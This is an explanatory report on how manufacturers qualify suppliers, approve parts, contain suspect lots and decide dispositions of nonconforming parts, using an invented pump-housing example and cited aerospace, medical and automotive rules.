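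### A score of 94 and a missing approval

Many companies combine the evidence into a weighted score. The pump maker in the invented example is comparing two suppliers for a housing that needs both machining and heat treatment. It grades each criterion out of 100 and approves suppliers with a weighted score of at least 80. The weights are also invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Supplier A | Supplier B |
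|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defect history | 35% | 96 | 88 |
| On-time delivery | 20% | 98 | 90 |
| Latest audit | 20% | 90 | 85 |
| Process capability | 15% | 92 | 86 |
| Response to complaints | 10% | 90 | 80 |
| **Weighted score** | **100%** | **94.0** | **86.7** |

On the evidence in the file, only Supplier B can supply the finished housing, although Supplier A ranks well ahead of it. Supplier A's certificate covers "precision machining of metal components", but the company also heat-treats housings in its own furnace, which no auditor has examined. Supplier B sends its housings to a heat-treatment company that the pump maker has already approved.

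Adding a criterion for special processes doesn't solve the problem. If the new criterion has a weight of 10% and A scores zero on it, A's total is 0.9 × 94 = 84.6, still a pass. A zero would pull A below 80 only if the weight were about 15% or more. A weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which is reasonable for late deliveries but makes no sense for a missing approval. Requirements like this belong in a separate pass-or-fail check before scoring.

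Software can do the check if the requirement and the certificate use the same terms. It can read the drawing, list the processes, and compare them with the scope and expiry date of each certificate. An AI model could probably also flag wording that doesn't match exactly. Somebody still has to find out whether "machining and finishing" includes heat treatment, and the reliable way is to ask the certification body. The pump maker could also approve A for machining alone and send the parts to the approved heat-treatment company. A ranking would not include that option, although it may be the best one.

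### Keeping, restricting and removing a supplier

AS9100 requires companies to review their suppliers' performance periodically, including conformity and on-time delivery, and to define what they will do about suppliers that fall short. ISO 13485 requires companies to plan how they monitor and re-evaluate suppliers, and to respond to failures in proportion to the risk. IATF 16949 requires car-parts makers to monitor disruptions at the customer's plant and the use of premium freight, which is expensive emergency shipping and often a sign that a supplier is in trouble.

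After lot 7, the pump maker could move the housing supplier to conditional status and require it to measure every bore before shipment. Software can count rejects and propose this, or impose it automatically under a rule that somebody approved earlier. Removing the supplier is harder. If no other company has the tooling, removal stops the pump line for months, and the people deciding will be under pressure to find the supplier acceptable. A company should therefore settle the grounds for removal in advance.

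A car maker's decision can have consequences for a supplier beyond lost orders. Ford gives supplier sites a quality status called Q1, which it can revoke. IATF (2024) announced in February that Ford had clarified its rules for notifying a supplier's certification body when Ford revokes Q1 or rates the supplier "RED". One customer's decision can therefore put at risk a certificate that other customers rely on.

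### How a car maker approves a part

Parts from an approved supplier still need their own approval. In the car industry, the customer approves them through the production part approval process (PPAP). The supplier runs the line with its production tools, measures and tests the parts, and assembles a file that includes the process analysis, the inspection plan, the measurements, and the capability and gauge studies. The cover document is the part submission warrant, on which a responsible person at the supplier declares that the samples represent production and meet the requirements.

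The customer then approves the part, rejects it, or grants interim approval, which allows shipments for a limited time or quantity while the supplier fixes a known problem. The supplier's signature makes someone answerable for the data but does not authorize volume shipments. How much the customer sees depends on the submission level. At Level 1 it generally receives only the warrant, at Level 3 it also receives samples and the full file, and at Level 5 it reviews the evidence at the supplier's plant.

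Ford divides the process into phases. As Huf describes them, the supplier first shows that it can run at the planned rate, and then that parts from at least one production stream meet the requirements. Next it shows the same for every stream, because two molds or two spindles can make slightly different parts. Finally, it shows that it has enough capacity for Ford's daily planning volume. Special processes such as heat treatment need their own evidence. For heat treatment, the supplier tests hardness on at least 30 parts and destroys at least nine for tests such as case depth, taking samples from the extremes of the furnace. The readings must stay within a band covering 90% of the tolerance.

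Approval effectively lapses when the process changes, so the supplier must make another submission after new tooling, a design change, or a different shift pattern. If the housing supplier had moved the boring operation to a second machine after approval without telling anyone, the pump maker's warrant would still have looked valid but would have covered a process the supplier no longer used.

Reviewers may also see less evidence for parts made further down the supply chain. A direct supplier to Ford must approve the parts it buys and include proof in its own submission, but SMP Automotive notes that the proof may be a summary, such as a list of approved warrants. Unless Ford exercises its right to see the underlying data, its reviewer may be approving an assembly based partly on a list that someone else compiled.

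Since June 23, 2025, Ford's requirements have included an electronic system, ePSW, for submitting warrants. IATF's *Ford CSRs and Quick Reference Guides have been updated* (2025) places the change in clause 8.3.4.4, on product approval. The announcement covers how suppliers submit warrants and does not mention transferring the decision to software. An electronic system can spare the reviewer some tedious work by rejecting forms with empty fields or missing attachments, but it cannot tell from a complete form whether the 125 measurements came from normal production or from hand-picked parts.

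In a process like Ford's for changes after approval, software could select the approvers while people still make the decision. When a supplier files a Supplier Request for Engineering Approval, a chart determines which people at Ford must approve it, based on the site's Q1 status and whether the part is safety-related. Each approver can add up to three reviewers, who may comment but cannot approve or reject the request.

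The rules change often. Ford revised its PPAP requirements in September 2024, February 2025 and June 2026, according to notices from IATF (2024), IATF (2025) and IATF (2026). The latest revision changed who must approve control plans and process failure analyses. A program that checks submissions against last year's rules will pass some that Ford should reject, so someone has to be responsible for updating it.

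### Letting a supplier accept parts for its customer

Aerospace customers sometimes send an inspector to the supplier's plant to accept parts before shipment. Under delegated product release verification, the customer authorizes the supplier to accept the parts on its behalf. SAE International's *AS9117A Delegated Product Release Verification* (2026), issued on June 12, sets the baseline requirements, and customers can add their own. GE, Pratt & Whitney, Boeing and Rolls-Royce are among the companies that delegate release this way, according to a workshop presentation from the Aviation Suppliers Association.

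The manufacturer remains responsible for the parts even when it delegates inspection to a supplier. AS9100 requires it to define the scope of any delegation, keep a register of delegations and monitor the supplier's work. Under FAA guidance, the manufacturer should also approve any delegation of inspection beyond its direct suppliers, so that a machining company does not pass the inspection to its own subcontractor without the manufacturer's knowledge.

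The requirements for the delegate are unusually specific. IAQG's *9117 Delegated Product Release Verification Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), written for the standard's previous edition, lists product knowledge and a periodic eye test, including color perception, unless the customer waives it. Training typically covers human factors, counterfeit parts, falsified records and the delegate's own accountability. Each customer must approve the delegate, who needs new approval after changing employers. Requalification might be annual or every two years.

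A separate standard, SAE International's *AS13001A Delegated Product Release Verification Training Requirements*, covers the training for engine suppliers. SAE reaffirmed it in May 2026. SAE's associated three-day course, *Common Training for DPRV Personnel*, teaches delegates to review documents, inspect parts visually, remeasure dimensions and check part markings. Delegates must also pass an assessment.

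These requirements are written for a human delegate. The table of contents of the European edition, iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* (2017), lists one section on qualifying personnel and another on their review of the product. A camera could inspect a surface and a program could compare the paperwork with the order, but neither could hold the delegate's authority under a scheme built around qualifying personnel.

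This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the delegate accepts parts for the customer but is employed by the company that wants to ship them. IAQG says the delegate should be independent of final inspection and should check the product after all other inspections are complete. This prevents delegates from approving their own inspection work, but it doesn't make them independent of their employer. Very small companies may be unable to separate the roles, in which case they must document an arrangement with the customer. The customer gets stronger protection by physically inspecting delivered parts itself, at intervals it sets according to risk, because otherwise it has little way to tell whether the delegate's checks are reliable.

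### When the papers are false

All of these approvals depend on documents that a dishonest supplier can forge. Between January 2019 and July 2023, AOG Technics, a British parts trader, sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged authorized release certificates. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine. The parts accounted for £6.9 million of the company's total revenue of more than £7.7 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

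The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on a home computer in Surrey. He also created false shipping records to suggest that the parts came directly from manufacturers such as Safran. He invented sales and quality managers whose names appeared on emails and documents, so a buyer who checked only for a quality manager's signature would not have detected the fraud.

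The fraud ended after an airline asked Safran in 2023 whether a certificate was authentic and Safran identified it as a fake. Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at TAP, the Portuguese airline, with exposing the scheme. British, American and European aviation authorities issued alerts, and airlines around the world grounded aircraft. Estimated losses to airlines and manufacturers exceeded £39.3 million, more than five times AOG's revenue. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025 and was sentenced to four years and eight months on February 23, 2026.

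Human checkpoints were probably missing at some buyers and failed at others. Any buyer that accepted parts on the strength of the certificates had a checkpoint that failed, because Zamora had forged the certificates. The missing step was to ask the supposed issuer about them. Regulation also left a gap. In 2015 FAA stated that its production rules do not cover aftermarket distributors, who sell replacement parts to airlines and repair shops without supplying a manufacturer.

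In June 2024 The New York Times reported that titanium with falsified records had reached Spirit AeroSystems, which made large structures for Boeing and Airbus, and that parts made from it were in some 737 Max, 787 and A220 jets built between 2019 and 2023. A parts supplier had noticed small corrosion holes in the metal. Boeing disclosed the problem to the FAA, which opened an investigation. Spirit removed the suspect titanium from production and said it had run more than 1,000 tests on the metal. Boeing and Airbus said testing had not revealed a safety problem. At the time, nobody had publicly established who forged the records.

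Clause 8.4.2 of *AS9100 Rev D* already required companies that relied on suppliers' test reports to evaluate the data in them. If a company or its customer had identified a raw material as a significant operational risk, the company also needed a process to validate the reports' accuracy, such as sending samples to an independent laboratory. The 2024 accounts don't show which buyers had classified the titanium this way, or whether any of them tested it before use. They suggest that the forged records passed through several companies' controls before anyone looked closely at the metal.

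Better document-reading software would be of limited help. Zamora started from genuine certificates, so the layout and wording could look right to a program as well as to a person. Software might notice a duplicate serial number or a trader with implausibly large stocks. It could confirm that a certificate is authentic if manufacturers let buyers look it up in the issuer's own records, but that would require only an ordinary database, not AI.

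### AI in supplier qualification

There is little published evidence on how well AI qualifies suppliers. Recent material mostly concerns what companies might delegate and how they feel about it. Foley & Lardner's *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* (2026), a law firm article, says that AI agents can now, or soon could, negotiate purchases and place orders with little human involvement. It cites a 2026 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting agents run a process from end to end. That figure doesn't measure whether an agent would have spotted the furnace outside supplier A's certificate.

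Foley & Lardner recommend stricter controls as AI systems become more autonomous. In the lowest tier, AI advises and people decide. In the middle tier, AI recommends and people approve. In the highest tier, AI acts alone under continuous monitoring. The lowest and middle tiers are hard to tell apart in supplier approval, because a person who decides to follow the AI's advice is also approving its recommendation. The difference between these two tiers matters less than whether that person sees the certificate and the audit report or only a score, such as 94.

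A manufacturer could test such a system on its own records. It would give the AI past suppliers' files as they stood on the day of approval, including files for suppliers that later shipped bad parts or turned out to have false certificates, and compare the AI's recommendations with what happened. The test would also have to count wrongly rejected suppliers, because an AI that rejected everyone would catch every fraud. But most companies have too few known frauds in their files to learn much about how well the system would detect new ones.

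## Containing suspect parts and accepting the containment

When the inspector put lot 7 on hold, the pump maker had contained one lot in one building, but the supplier had shipped nine others. Containment is the third discipline of an 8D report, and someone has to judge whether the search was wide enough and the sorting good enough for it to be complete.

### From the stop order to the clean label

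*Supplier Containment Instruction* (2022), which the steering-system maker Nexteer gives its suppliers, describes containment step by step. The supplier stops shipping and quarantines the part wherever it might be. For the housings, that means the supplier's finished stock, trucks on the road, the pump maker's stockroom and assembly line, and finished pumps. It also means spare parts, which are often in a different warehouse. Nexteer also tells suppliers to search "hidden factories", the informal places where people set parts aside or rework them outside the official process. A computer can block lot 7 in the inventory system, but that won't quarantine parts left in places like a bin under a workbench.

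Each suspect batch gets a label with the date, part number, defect and the person responsible for follow-up. The batch then goes somewhere secure, preferably a locked cage. Huf's *Customer Specific Requirements* (2025), which passes on the rules of the car maker Stellantis, requires a closed area with restricted access and a list of everything in it. If parts are too big to lock up, the supplier can mark them in red or destroy them.

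Next, the supplier identifies the first and last parts that could have the defect, which Nexteer calls the break points, and inspects everything between them. Parts that pass need a mark, such as a dot of paint or a box label, because inspected parts otherwise look the same as uninspected ones.

The customer should hear about the problem before most of this work is finished. Within 24 hours of Nexteer's problem report, the supplier must describe its containment, say what will happen to suspect parts at Nexteer's plants and in transit, and give the date of the next good shipment. It must also give the name, title and phone number of the person who provided the information. General Motors (GM) expects suppliers to record the initial containment on a worksheet or something similar, according to SMP Automotive's *General Motors Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025).

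Containment continues after the first sort. Nexteer recommends keeping it until the customer has received and used the equivalent of at least three shifts of corrected production, and its supplier quality engineer can set a longer period.

### Finding the first and last suspect part

Lot numbers are usually the quickest way to trace parts, but lots are administrative units, so a defect may not start and stop at their boundaries. Tracing by date, tool or operator can follow the cause more closely. A Ford (2026) recall notice covers, among other vehicles, 2022 Expeditions built at the Kentucky Truck plant from April 15, 2021 through December 1, 2022, and directs dealers to lists of the individual vehicles.

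If an inspection gauge turns out to be faulty, every part inspectors have accepted with it since it was last known to be accurate is suspect. FAA guidance calls for an evaluation when inspectors have accepted an article using an out-of-tolerance gauge. It also recommends traceability from raw material to finished product, including for split lots. Splitting lots is a common way to lose track of parts. If a stockroom clerk tops up a box from lot 9 with 60 housings from lot 8, a search for lot 8 by lot number will miss those 60.

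In the example, the supplier's tool log shows that one boring tool cut lots 5 to 8. Software can find this in seconds by joining the log to the lot records. It could also compare the log with the bore measurements and flag a jump in diameter where nobody recorded a tool change. If the supplier has no measurements from that day, somebody has to ask the machinist.

### What a sort leaves behind

Three undersized bores in a sample of 50 is 6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in lot 7 runs from roughly 1% to 17%. Lots 5 to 8 contain 1,600 housings, so at 6% about 96 would be undersized. This assumes the rate is the same in all four lots, which is doubtful if the tool was wearing out, since lot 8 would then be worse than lot 5.

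If one sort finds 80% of the defective housings, about 19 remain. A second, independent sort that finds 80% of those leaves about 4.

Now suppose the operator logged the tool change one lot too early and the worn tool also cut lot 9. Nobody sorts that lot, which has another 24 undersized housings.

| Expected undersized housings | If 1% are defective | If 6% | If 17% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In lots 5 to 8, before sorting | 16 | 96 | 272 |
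| After one sort | 3 | 19 | 54 |
| After two sorts | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| After two sorts, with lot 9 left out by mistake | 5 | 28 | 79 |

At 6%, leaving out lot 9 lets through more defective housings than skipping the second sort. A third sort of lots 5 to 8 would remove only about 3 of the 28 that remain. Whoever accepts the containment should therefore spend at least as much time checking which lots it covers as reviewing the sorting results, although the sorting results take up most of the report.

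A quick check is to measure some housings just outside the boundary, in lots 4 and 9. If lot 9 contains 24 undersized bores, a random sample of 50 has about a 4% chance of missing them all. If it contains just 4, the chance is about 58%. Measuring every housing in both lots would add 800 to the 1,600, which seems reasonable for an infusion pump but may be too much for a cheap bracket.

### How many defects inspectors and gauges find

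The assumed 80% is close to what trained people achieve by eye. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories reported an experiment in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, a sort of the 1,600 housings would miss about 14 bad ones and reject more than 500 good ones. Someone would then have to re-examine the rejects while the assembly line waited.

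Measuring the housing bores with a gauge improves on a visual check by less than one might expect. With the worn tool, the bores averaged 12.0023 mm with a standard deviation of 0.0015 mm, against a minimum of 12.000 mm. SMP Automotive's limit for accepting a gauge without asking an engineer is a random error, counted as six standard deviations, equal to 10% of the tolerance. If the errors are normally distributed, a gauge at that limit would pass about 14% of the undersized bores. A gauge at 30%, where rejection begins, would pass about 29%.

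Nearly all the undersized bores that the better gauge misses are less than a thousandth of a millimeter too small, so they are the least likely to make a pump bind, but they still fail the drawing. A second sort with a similar gauge would catch only about two-thirds of them, because most are borderline. If the gauge consistently reads high, measuring again with the same gauge repeats the error. An independent sort needs a separately calibrated gauge as well as a different inspector.

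The pump maker could also tighten the sort limit and reject any housing whose bore measures below 12.001 mm. With the better gauge, almost no undersized bores would get through, but the sort would set aside about 320 of the 1,600 housings instead of about 110, and most of the extra rejects would be good. Software can apply either limit, but choosing between them means weighing a shortage of housings against the harm a tight bore could cause.

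No single detection rate applies to machine vision, because the rate depends on the defect, the lighting and the rejection threshold. Roth and colleagues, in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022), reported a score of 99.6% on MVTec AD, a widely used collection of photographs of manufactured items. That score is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen defective image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A camera on a production line could catch a much smaller share of defects, depending on the threshold. A harder successor, MVTec AD 2, appeared in 2025 and includes changes in lighting. The methods tested at its release averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they located the defective area.

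A factory can measure how well its sort works by mixing in housings it knows are undersized and counting how many the sort catches. This works whether people, gauges or cameras inspect the parts, but it requires many planted housings. A sort that catches all 20 planted housings could still, at the 95% confidence level, be missing as many as 14% of defects.

### Placing a hold and lifting it

Lifting a hold by mistake is more dangerous than placing one by mistake, so it makes sense to let software place the hold as soon as a gauge records an undersized bore and have a person decide when to lift it.

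A mistaken hold still leads to extra storage, overtime and late deliveries. According to SMP Automotive, Ford's 2025 rules require a supplier that cannot meet the planned volume to notify the receiving plant and the buyer within 24 hours. The *Supplier Escalation Model* from Webasto, a maker of car roofs, lists both a failed containment and a stopped assembly line as grounds for supervising a supplier more closely. A supplier that might be penalized either way has a motive to limit how many parts it holds, which is a good reason to let a computer place the first hold.

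The case for automatic holds is weaker when a patient depends on the product. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because their sound-reducing foam could break down and users could inhale the particles. The FDA told people using the affected ventilators not to stop or change treatment before talking to their health care provider, since some of them were safer with a possibly defective ventilator than without one.

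After a recall in 2022, Abbott shut its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and put specialized formulas for people with metabolic disorders on hold. In April, the FDA allowed the company to release some of them, case by case, to patients with an urgent need. Neither a blanket hold nor a general release would have served those patients, and deciding who should get the formula required medical judgment.

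For the infusion pump, software could still block finished pumps in the factory's own warehouse. The company can reverse the block, and a few hours' delay will rarely hurt anyone. But the block should immediately alert someone who knows how many pumps hospitals have in reserve, and that person should have a deadline to confirm, narrow or lift it. The company should not automate the decision to tell hospitals to stop using pumps they already have, because the software cannot determine which patients have an alternative.

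Sometimes the law itself imposes a hold. US dealers may not deliver a new vehicle under a safety recall until they complete the repair, and the civil penalty is up to $27,168 per vehicle, according to a second Ford (2026) notice. A dealer's computer can easily enforce this hold because the condition for release is a completed repair.

Under FAA guidance, if a manufacturer accepts parts using inspection software it has not yet formally approved, it should treat them as nonconforming until it approves the software. Being able to trace and recall the parts after shipment is no substitute for that approval. To ship them sooner, the manufacturer needs another means of acceptance that the FAA has approved.

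### Who can stop a shipment

Clause 5.3.2 of IATF 16949 gives staff the authority to stop shipment and production, and requires every shift to have someone in charge of product conformity or delegated responsibility for it. DEKRA's *Delta-Analysis IATF 16949:2016 vs. ISO/TS 16949:2009*, a certification body's comparison of the standard with its predecessor, lists the authority to stop delivery as an expansion of the older text. In comments included in the analysis, IAOB, one of the IATF's oversight offices, infers that the assigned staff must always be available to prevent a release.

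A program that blocks shipments overnight would serve the purpose of the clause, but the plant would still need a responsible person on that shift. In practice, that person matters most when the evidence isn't in the computer, such as when an operator reports that a machine sounds wrong. Customers often decide when shipments may restart.

### Controlled shipping

When a customer no longer trusts a supplier's own checks, it can impose controlled shipping. At level 1, the supplier adds a separate inspection at its own plant to its normal controls. At level 2, a third party also inspects the parts. Level 2 is the double sort from the calculation, although the two inspections are independent only to the extent that their gauges are.

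Nexteer considers controlled shipping when a problem is repeated, severe or long-lasting, or when containment has failed. Its engineer must notify the supplier in a live conversation, not by voicemail, and follow up in writing with the exit criteria. Level 2 inspection normally takes place outside the supplier's premises. The two companies agree on the inspector, but the supplier issues the purchase order and pays. The inspector therefore accepts parts for Nexteer while under contract to the supplier, much like the delegates who release aerospace parts for their customers.

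Only the customer can end controlled shipping. The supplier applies to exit with evidence that it has found and verified the root cause, revised its documents and recorded no defects during the containment period. Nexteer's supplier quality engineer then judges whether the supplier has met the criteria, and Nexteer confirms the exit in a letter. A supplier leaving level 2 may have to stay at level 1 for a while.

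A chart showing zero defects doesn't by itself prove that production has been corrected, because a gauge that misses every undersized bore would produce the same chart. Before signing, the engineer could ask how many known bad housings the sort had caught in a test.

Webasto requires two signatures at each of its first three levels of supplier escalation. At the second escalation level, a supplier development engineer or manager signs with the buyer responsible for the supplier, and a level 1 inspection becomes an option. The third requires signatures from more senior people in purchasing and usually quality, and a third-party inspection becomes an option. A computer could check some of the escalation triggers, such as a monthly reject rate above target, but Webasto may exempt a supplier that meets the triggers if someone documents the decision and the reason.

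Car makers also require extra inspection when a new part launches, before anyone has found a defect. Nexteer requires it for at least 90 production days, and a nonconformity found in a pilot or prototype run resets the count. GM requires it until the assigned supplier quality engineer or a designate releases the supplier. Huf notes that PPAP approval alone does not end the inspection for Stellantis parts.

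Nexteer makes an exception for precautionary containment after events such as a long shutdown, a power failure or a major repair. The supplier may end this containment itself once it meets criteria that both companies have approved. Of all these exits from containment, this one is the best candidate for automation, because people have already approved the criteria and there is no known defect.

### Which notices have deadlines

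If pumps with undersized bores have already left the factory, the company must also decide whom to notify. Some notification duties have a deadline, but the event from which it is counted varies.

| Notice | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation failure report to the FAA (14 CFR 21.3) | 24 hours, extended over weekends and holidays | the company determines that a reportable failure or defect has occurred |
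| Aviation quality escape (14 CFR 21.137(n)) | none stated | |
| Device correction or removal, to FDA (21 CFR 806.10) | 10 working days | the company starts the correction or removal |
| Vehicle safety defect, to the US road safety agency (49 CFR 573.6) | 5 working days | the company determines that the defect is related to safety |
| Supplier's first response to Nexteer | 24 hours | the supplier receives the problem report |
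| Level 2 controlled shipping at GM, to the certification body | 5 business days | GM imposes it |

Section 21.137(n) requires procedures for identifying and analyzing escapes and starting corrective action. The regulation sets no time limit and does not mention notifying anyone. FAA guidance adds that a manufacturer should notify users when it recalls articles for a suspected or known nonconformity, but the guidance also sets no deadline. Section 21.3 is stricter but narrower. It covers defects that have led to a listed serious event, such as engine failure or brake system failure, and defects in products already released that could lead to one. For the fuel pump, the 24-hour reporting period begins only after somebody judges that a tight bore could stop an engine.

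Part 806 applies to manufacturers that correct or remove medical devices to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present one. A "correction" includes repairing, adjusting, relabeling or inspecting a device without moving it from the place where it is used. No report is due if the affected devices are still under the manufacturer's control and it has released none of the affected lot for sale or use. If the manufacturer decides that an action is not reportable, section 806.20 requires it to record its justification and have "a designated person" review and evaluate it. This is one of the few containment rules that clearly requires a human decision.

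In all three industries, the legal deadlines for reporting a problem start with the company's own determination, so a company can gain time by putting that determination off. Regulators do punish such delays. In 2014 GM agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty, for reporting its defective ignition switches late. A quality system could reduce the temptation to delay by starting an internal clock when the first evidence arrives and sending the case to a named person for a decision. Software is well suited to running that clock because the people who would otherwise run it may benefit from waiting.

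The two contractual deadlines in the table leave less room for delay because an outside event triggers them. The GM rule comes from SMR's *Global Supplier Manual Appendix E* (2025), which passes on the requirements in force from March 2025. According to IATF, GM updated the section containing the rule in October 2025, and Ford clarified its rules on customer notification in June 2026, so suppliers should check the current texts.

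## Deciding whether nonconforming parts may be used

The pump maker now has undersized housings in a locked cage and must decide what to do with them. In an American aircraft factory, under section 21.137(h) of the FAA rules, "only authorized individuals may make disposition determinations." This requirement is the same whether a housing is thrown away or put in a fuel pump, although most other rules on the subject distinguish between the two.

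### From a review board to authorized individuals

Companies seeking a production certificate once had to submit an outline of their materials review system, under rules that FAA (2010) dates to October 1964. A stricter rule covered manufacturers that held a type certificate, which approves a design, but no production certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Production inspection system* required them to set up a Materials Review Board with representatives from inspection and engineering. The board reviewed parts that departed from the design but the company still hoped to install.

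The FAA (2006) proposed a single quality system for all production approval holders. It also proposed to abolish the type of approval that required a board. In January 2005, only three manufacturers held that approval. The agency based the proposed text on the production-certificate rule, but added that the authorized individuals must have "the appropriate qualifications". The final rule, in force since April 14, 2010, omits those words. The FAA received more than 65 comments on the quality-system requirements, many about the burden on small companies, but its discussion of them doesn't explain the omission.

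The regulation requires authorization, but not a review board, an engineer or a degree. FAA guidance adds that manufacturers should have a material review board, and that authorized individuals should judge whether accepting a faulty part amounts to a major or a minor change to the approved design. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA must approve a major change. Because accepting a faulty part amounts to changing the design for that part, the decision needs engineers as well as inspectors.

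The 2009 rule also requires companies to make discarded articles "unusable". Boeing, GE and an industry association had asked the FAA to use "scrap" instead, but it refused because manufacturers often find new uses for scrapped parts.

### Whose consent each industry requires

Aerospace companies must also follow clause 8.7.1 of AS9100D, which *Control of Nonconforming Outputs* reproduces. A company needs a process for approving the people who decide dispositions. To use a part as is or repair it, the company also needs approval from the organization responsible for the design, or its delegate. If the part departs from the contract, the customer must authorize the disposition too. For example, a machining company working to another company's drawing cannot accept an undersized bore on its own authority.

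For medical devices, clause 8.3.2 of ISO 13485 requires that a concession be justified and approved, with a record of who approved it. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, is usually also responsible for its design, so the approval can come from inside the company. The company must still meet the applicable regulatory requirements, so the approver cannot use a concession to excuse a device from the terms on which a regulator allowed it onto the market.

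Car makers keep more control over this decision. Under clause 8.7.1.1 of IATF 16949, a supplier that wants to use a nonconforming part as it is or repair it must get the customer's authorization before further processing. If the customer grants a concession, the supplier must track the date or quantity at which it runs out and label every container shipped under it. If the housing supplier wants a concession, the pump maker must approve the request before passing it to the car maker.

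| Decision on the housing | Aircraft fuel pump | Infusion pump | Car coolant pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap | An authorized individual decides; the company makes the part unusable | Whoever has authority under the company's procedure decides | The company records who decided and makes the part unusable before disposal |
| Rework to the drawing | An authorized individual decides; the company verifies the result | The company follows an approved procedure that considers possible harm from the rework | The company analyzes the risk first; the customer approves if it requires this |
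| Repair, or use as is | The design organization approves; the customer authorizes any departure from the contract | The company justifies and approves a concession, within regulatory requirements | The customer authorizes it before further processing |

The infusion pump's standard is the only one that never requires the customer's consent. A hospital would have little basis for judging a bore diameter, so the omission is less odd than it looks for a product connected to a patient's vein.

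### Reviewing one housing

Suppose one of the three housings has a bore of 11.998 mm, against a minimum of 12.000 mm. The review starts with the nonconformance record. In *Boeing Defense, Space & Security Requirements for Supplier Material Review Authority*, Wang (2012) asks for a plain statement of what the condition "should be" and what it "is", with enough detail for an engineer to decide from the record alone. The engineer needs the measurement, its position along the bore, the part and record numbers, and any other fault on the same housing, so "bore undersized" would not be enough.

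Under these Boeing rules, the supplier may continue planned work at its own risk while the engineer decides, provided the work doesn't alter or hide the defect. For example, the supplier could drill the mounting holes but not press a shaft into the bore.

The engineer then considers fit, function, strength and life. Say the housing is aluminum and the steel shaft that turns in it can be up to 11.990 mm in diameter. With the largest shaft at 20°C, a bore at the drawing minimum leaves 0.010 mm of clearance, and this one leaves 0.008 mm. The shaft fits and turns freely on the bench.

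Aluminum shrinks more than steel in the cold, by about 11 millionths of its length per °C. Cooling a 12 mm bore from 20°C to −40°C therefore reduces the clearance by 11 × 10⁻⁶ × 12 × 60, or about 0.008 mm. That leaves about 0.002 mm in a bore at the drawing minimum and practically none in the 11.998 mm bore, where the shaft may seize.

An aircraft fuel pump or a car's coolant pump may have to start at such temperatures, so using the housing as it is would be a bad idea in either. An infusion pump runs indoors, so the clearance may be enough. But a tighter bore also adds friction. If the pump detects a blocked line partly from its motor's load, the engineer has to check that the alarm still works. The extra friction could also wear out the bore sooner.

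Strength isn't a concern here, because an undersized bore leaves extra metal. For parts that have lost strength, Wang includes a classification based on the margin of safety, the fraction by which a part's strength exceeds the load it must carry. If the drawing gives a margin of 0.40, a repaired part with a margin of 0.25 can still get ordinary approval, but only if no repair would restore full strength and replacing the part would involve "major replacement costs". Otherwise a senior project engineer must approve it. Software can calculate the margin, but a person has to decide which costs are major and whether they justify a weaker part.

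For the housing, rework is the obvious choice. To reach the middle of the tolerance, 12.010 mm, the machinist must remove 0.006 mm from each side. A boring tool may rub instead of cutting at that depth, so the shop might prefer to hone the bore with an abrasive. If the design documents don't provide for honing, the job counts as a repair under Boeing's rules, even if the finished bore is the right size. The reviewer therefore has to know how the shop will do the work as well as the size it will produce.

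After rework, an inspector measures the bore again and should also check its roundness and surface, which may have changed. If the machinist has cut past 12.020 mm, the housing goes back for another decision, perhaps to fit a sleeve. The record then describes the part as delivered. The FAA requires manufacturers to keep such records for at least five years, or ten for critical components. According to the FAA, GE had suggested 40 years.

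### Why scrapping takes less authority

Using a defective housing by mistake is more serious than scrapping a good one, because it can stop an engine rather than just waste the price of the part. *Space and Launch Requirements Addendum to AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (Morehead, Tran and Binondo, 2018) provides two levels of review for US military space programs. At a preliminary review, quality staff may scrap a part if it is obviously unfit and uneconomic to fix, return it to the supplier, or repair or rework it using a procedure the review board has already approved. They may not accept it as it is. That decision goes to the board, which includes a customer representative, along with a written engineering analysis.

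Other rules also distinguish between using a nonconforming part and scrapping it. The FAA's old board requirement applied to parts that a company was considering for installation. The FDA's former device regulation required a justification and a signature from whoever authorized the use of a nonconforming product, but not from whoever scrapped one. Section 21.137(h) is stricter because scrapping is also a disposition. An aircraft manufacturer must therefore authorize the inspector who scraps housings, although it can limit that inspector's authority to scrapping.

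Scrapping a part needs a lower level of authority but can still cause harm, because a rejected housing looks much like a good one and somebody short of parts may take it from the bin. AS9100D requires companies to mark scrapped parts permanently and conspicuously, or keep them under positive control, until they have made them physically unusable. Under Boeing's rules for suppliers that build to its drawings, the record stays open until then. Boeing also tells these suppliers to ask program management about other uses before disposing of expensive items such as windshields and wing spars.

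Scrapping can also destroy evidence. The three housings from lot 7 have tool marks that the engineer investigating the cause will want to see. A program that scraps every reject immediately should instead set some aside for the investigation before scrapping the rest.

### How Boeing lends its authority to suppliers

A supplier that builds to Boeing's drawings can receive limited permission to accept departures from them, called material review authority. Boeing's defense business grants it in a letter that specifies the programs and products. Under Boeing's *Delegation of Material Review Authority* (2009), the supplier has no such authority over products the letter doesn't cover, even if the contract for them includes the clause on material review authority. The supplier may not pass the authority to its own subcontractors unless the letter allows it, according to Boeing's *Material Review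 Authority* (2011).

The authority belongs to particular people as well as to the company. For contracts with its Houston site, Boeing asks applicants for the names and résumés of the quality and engineering staff who would do the reviews. Wang sets out the qualifications that the FAA left out of its regulation. An engineer who decides dispositions needs a relevant engineering degree or a different degree that Boeing has individually approved. Both the supplier's review board and Boeing must approve each engineer. The supplier audits new reviewers every quarter for at least a year and removes anyone who has not reviewed Boeing parts for 18 months.

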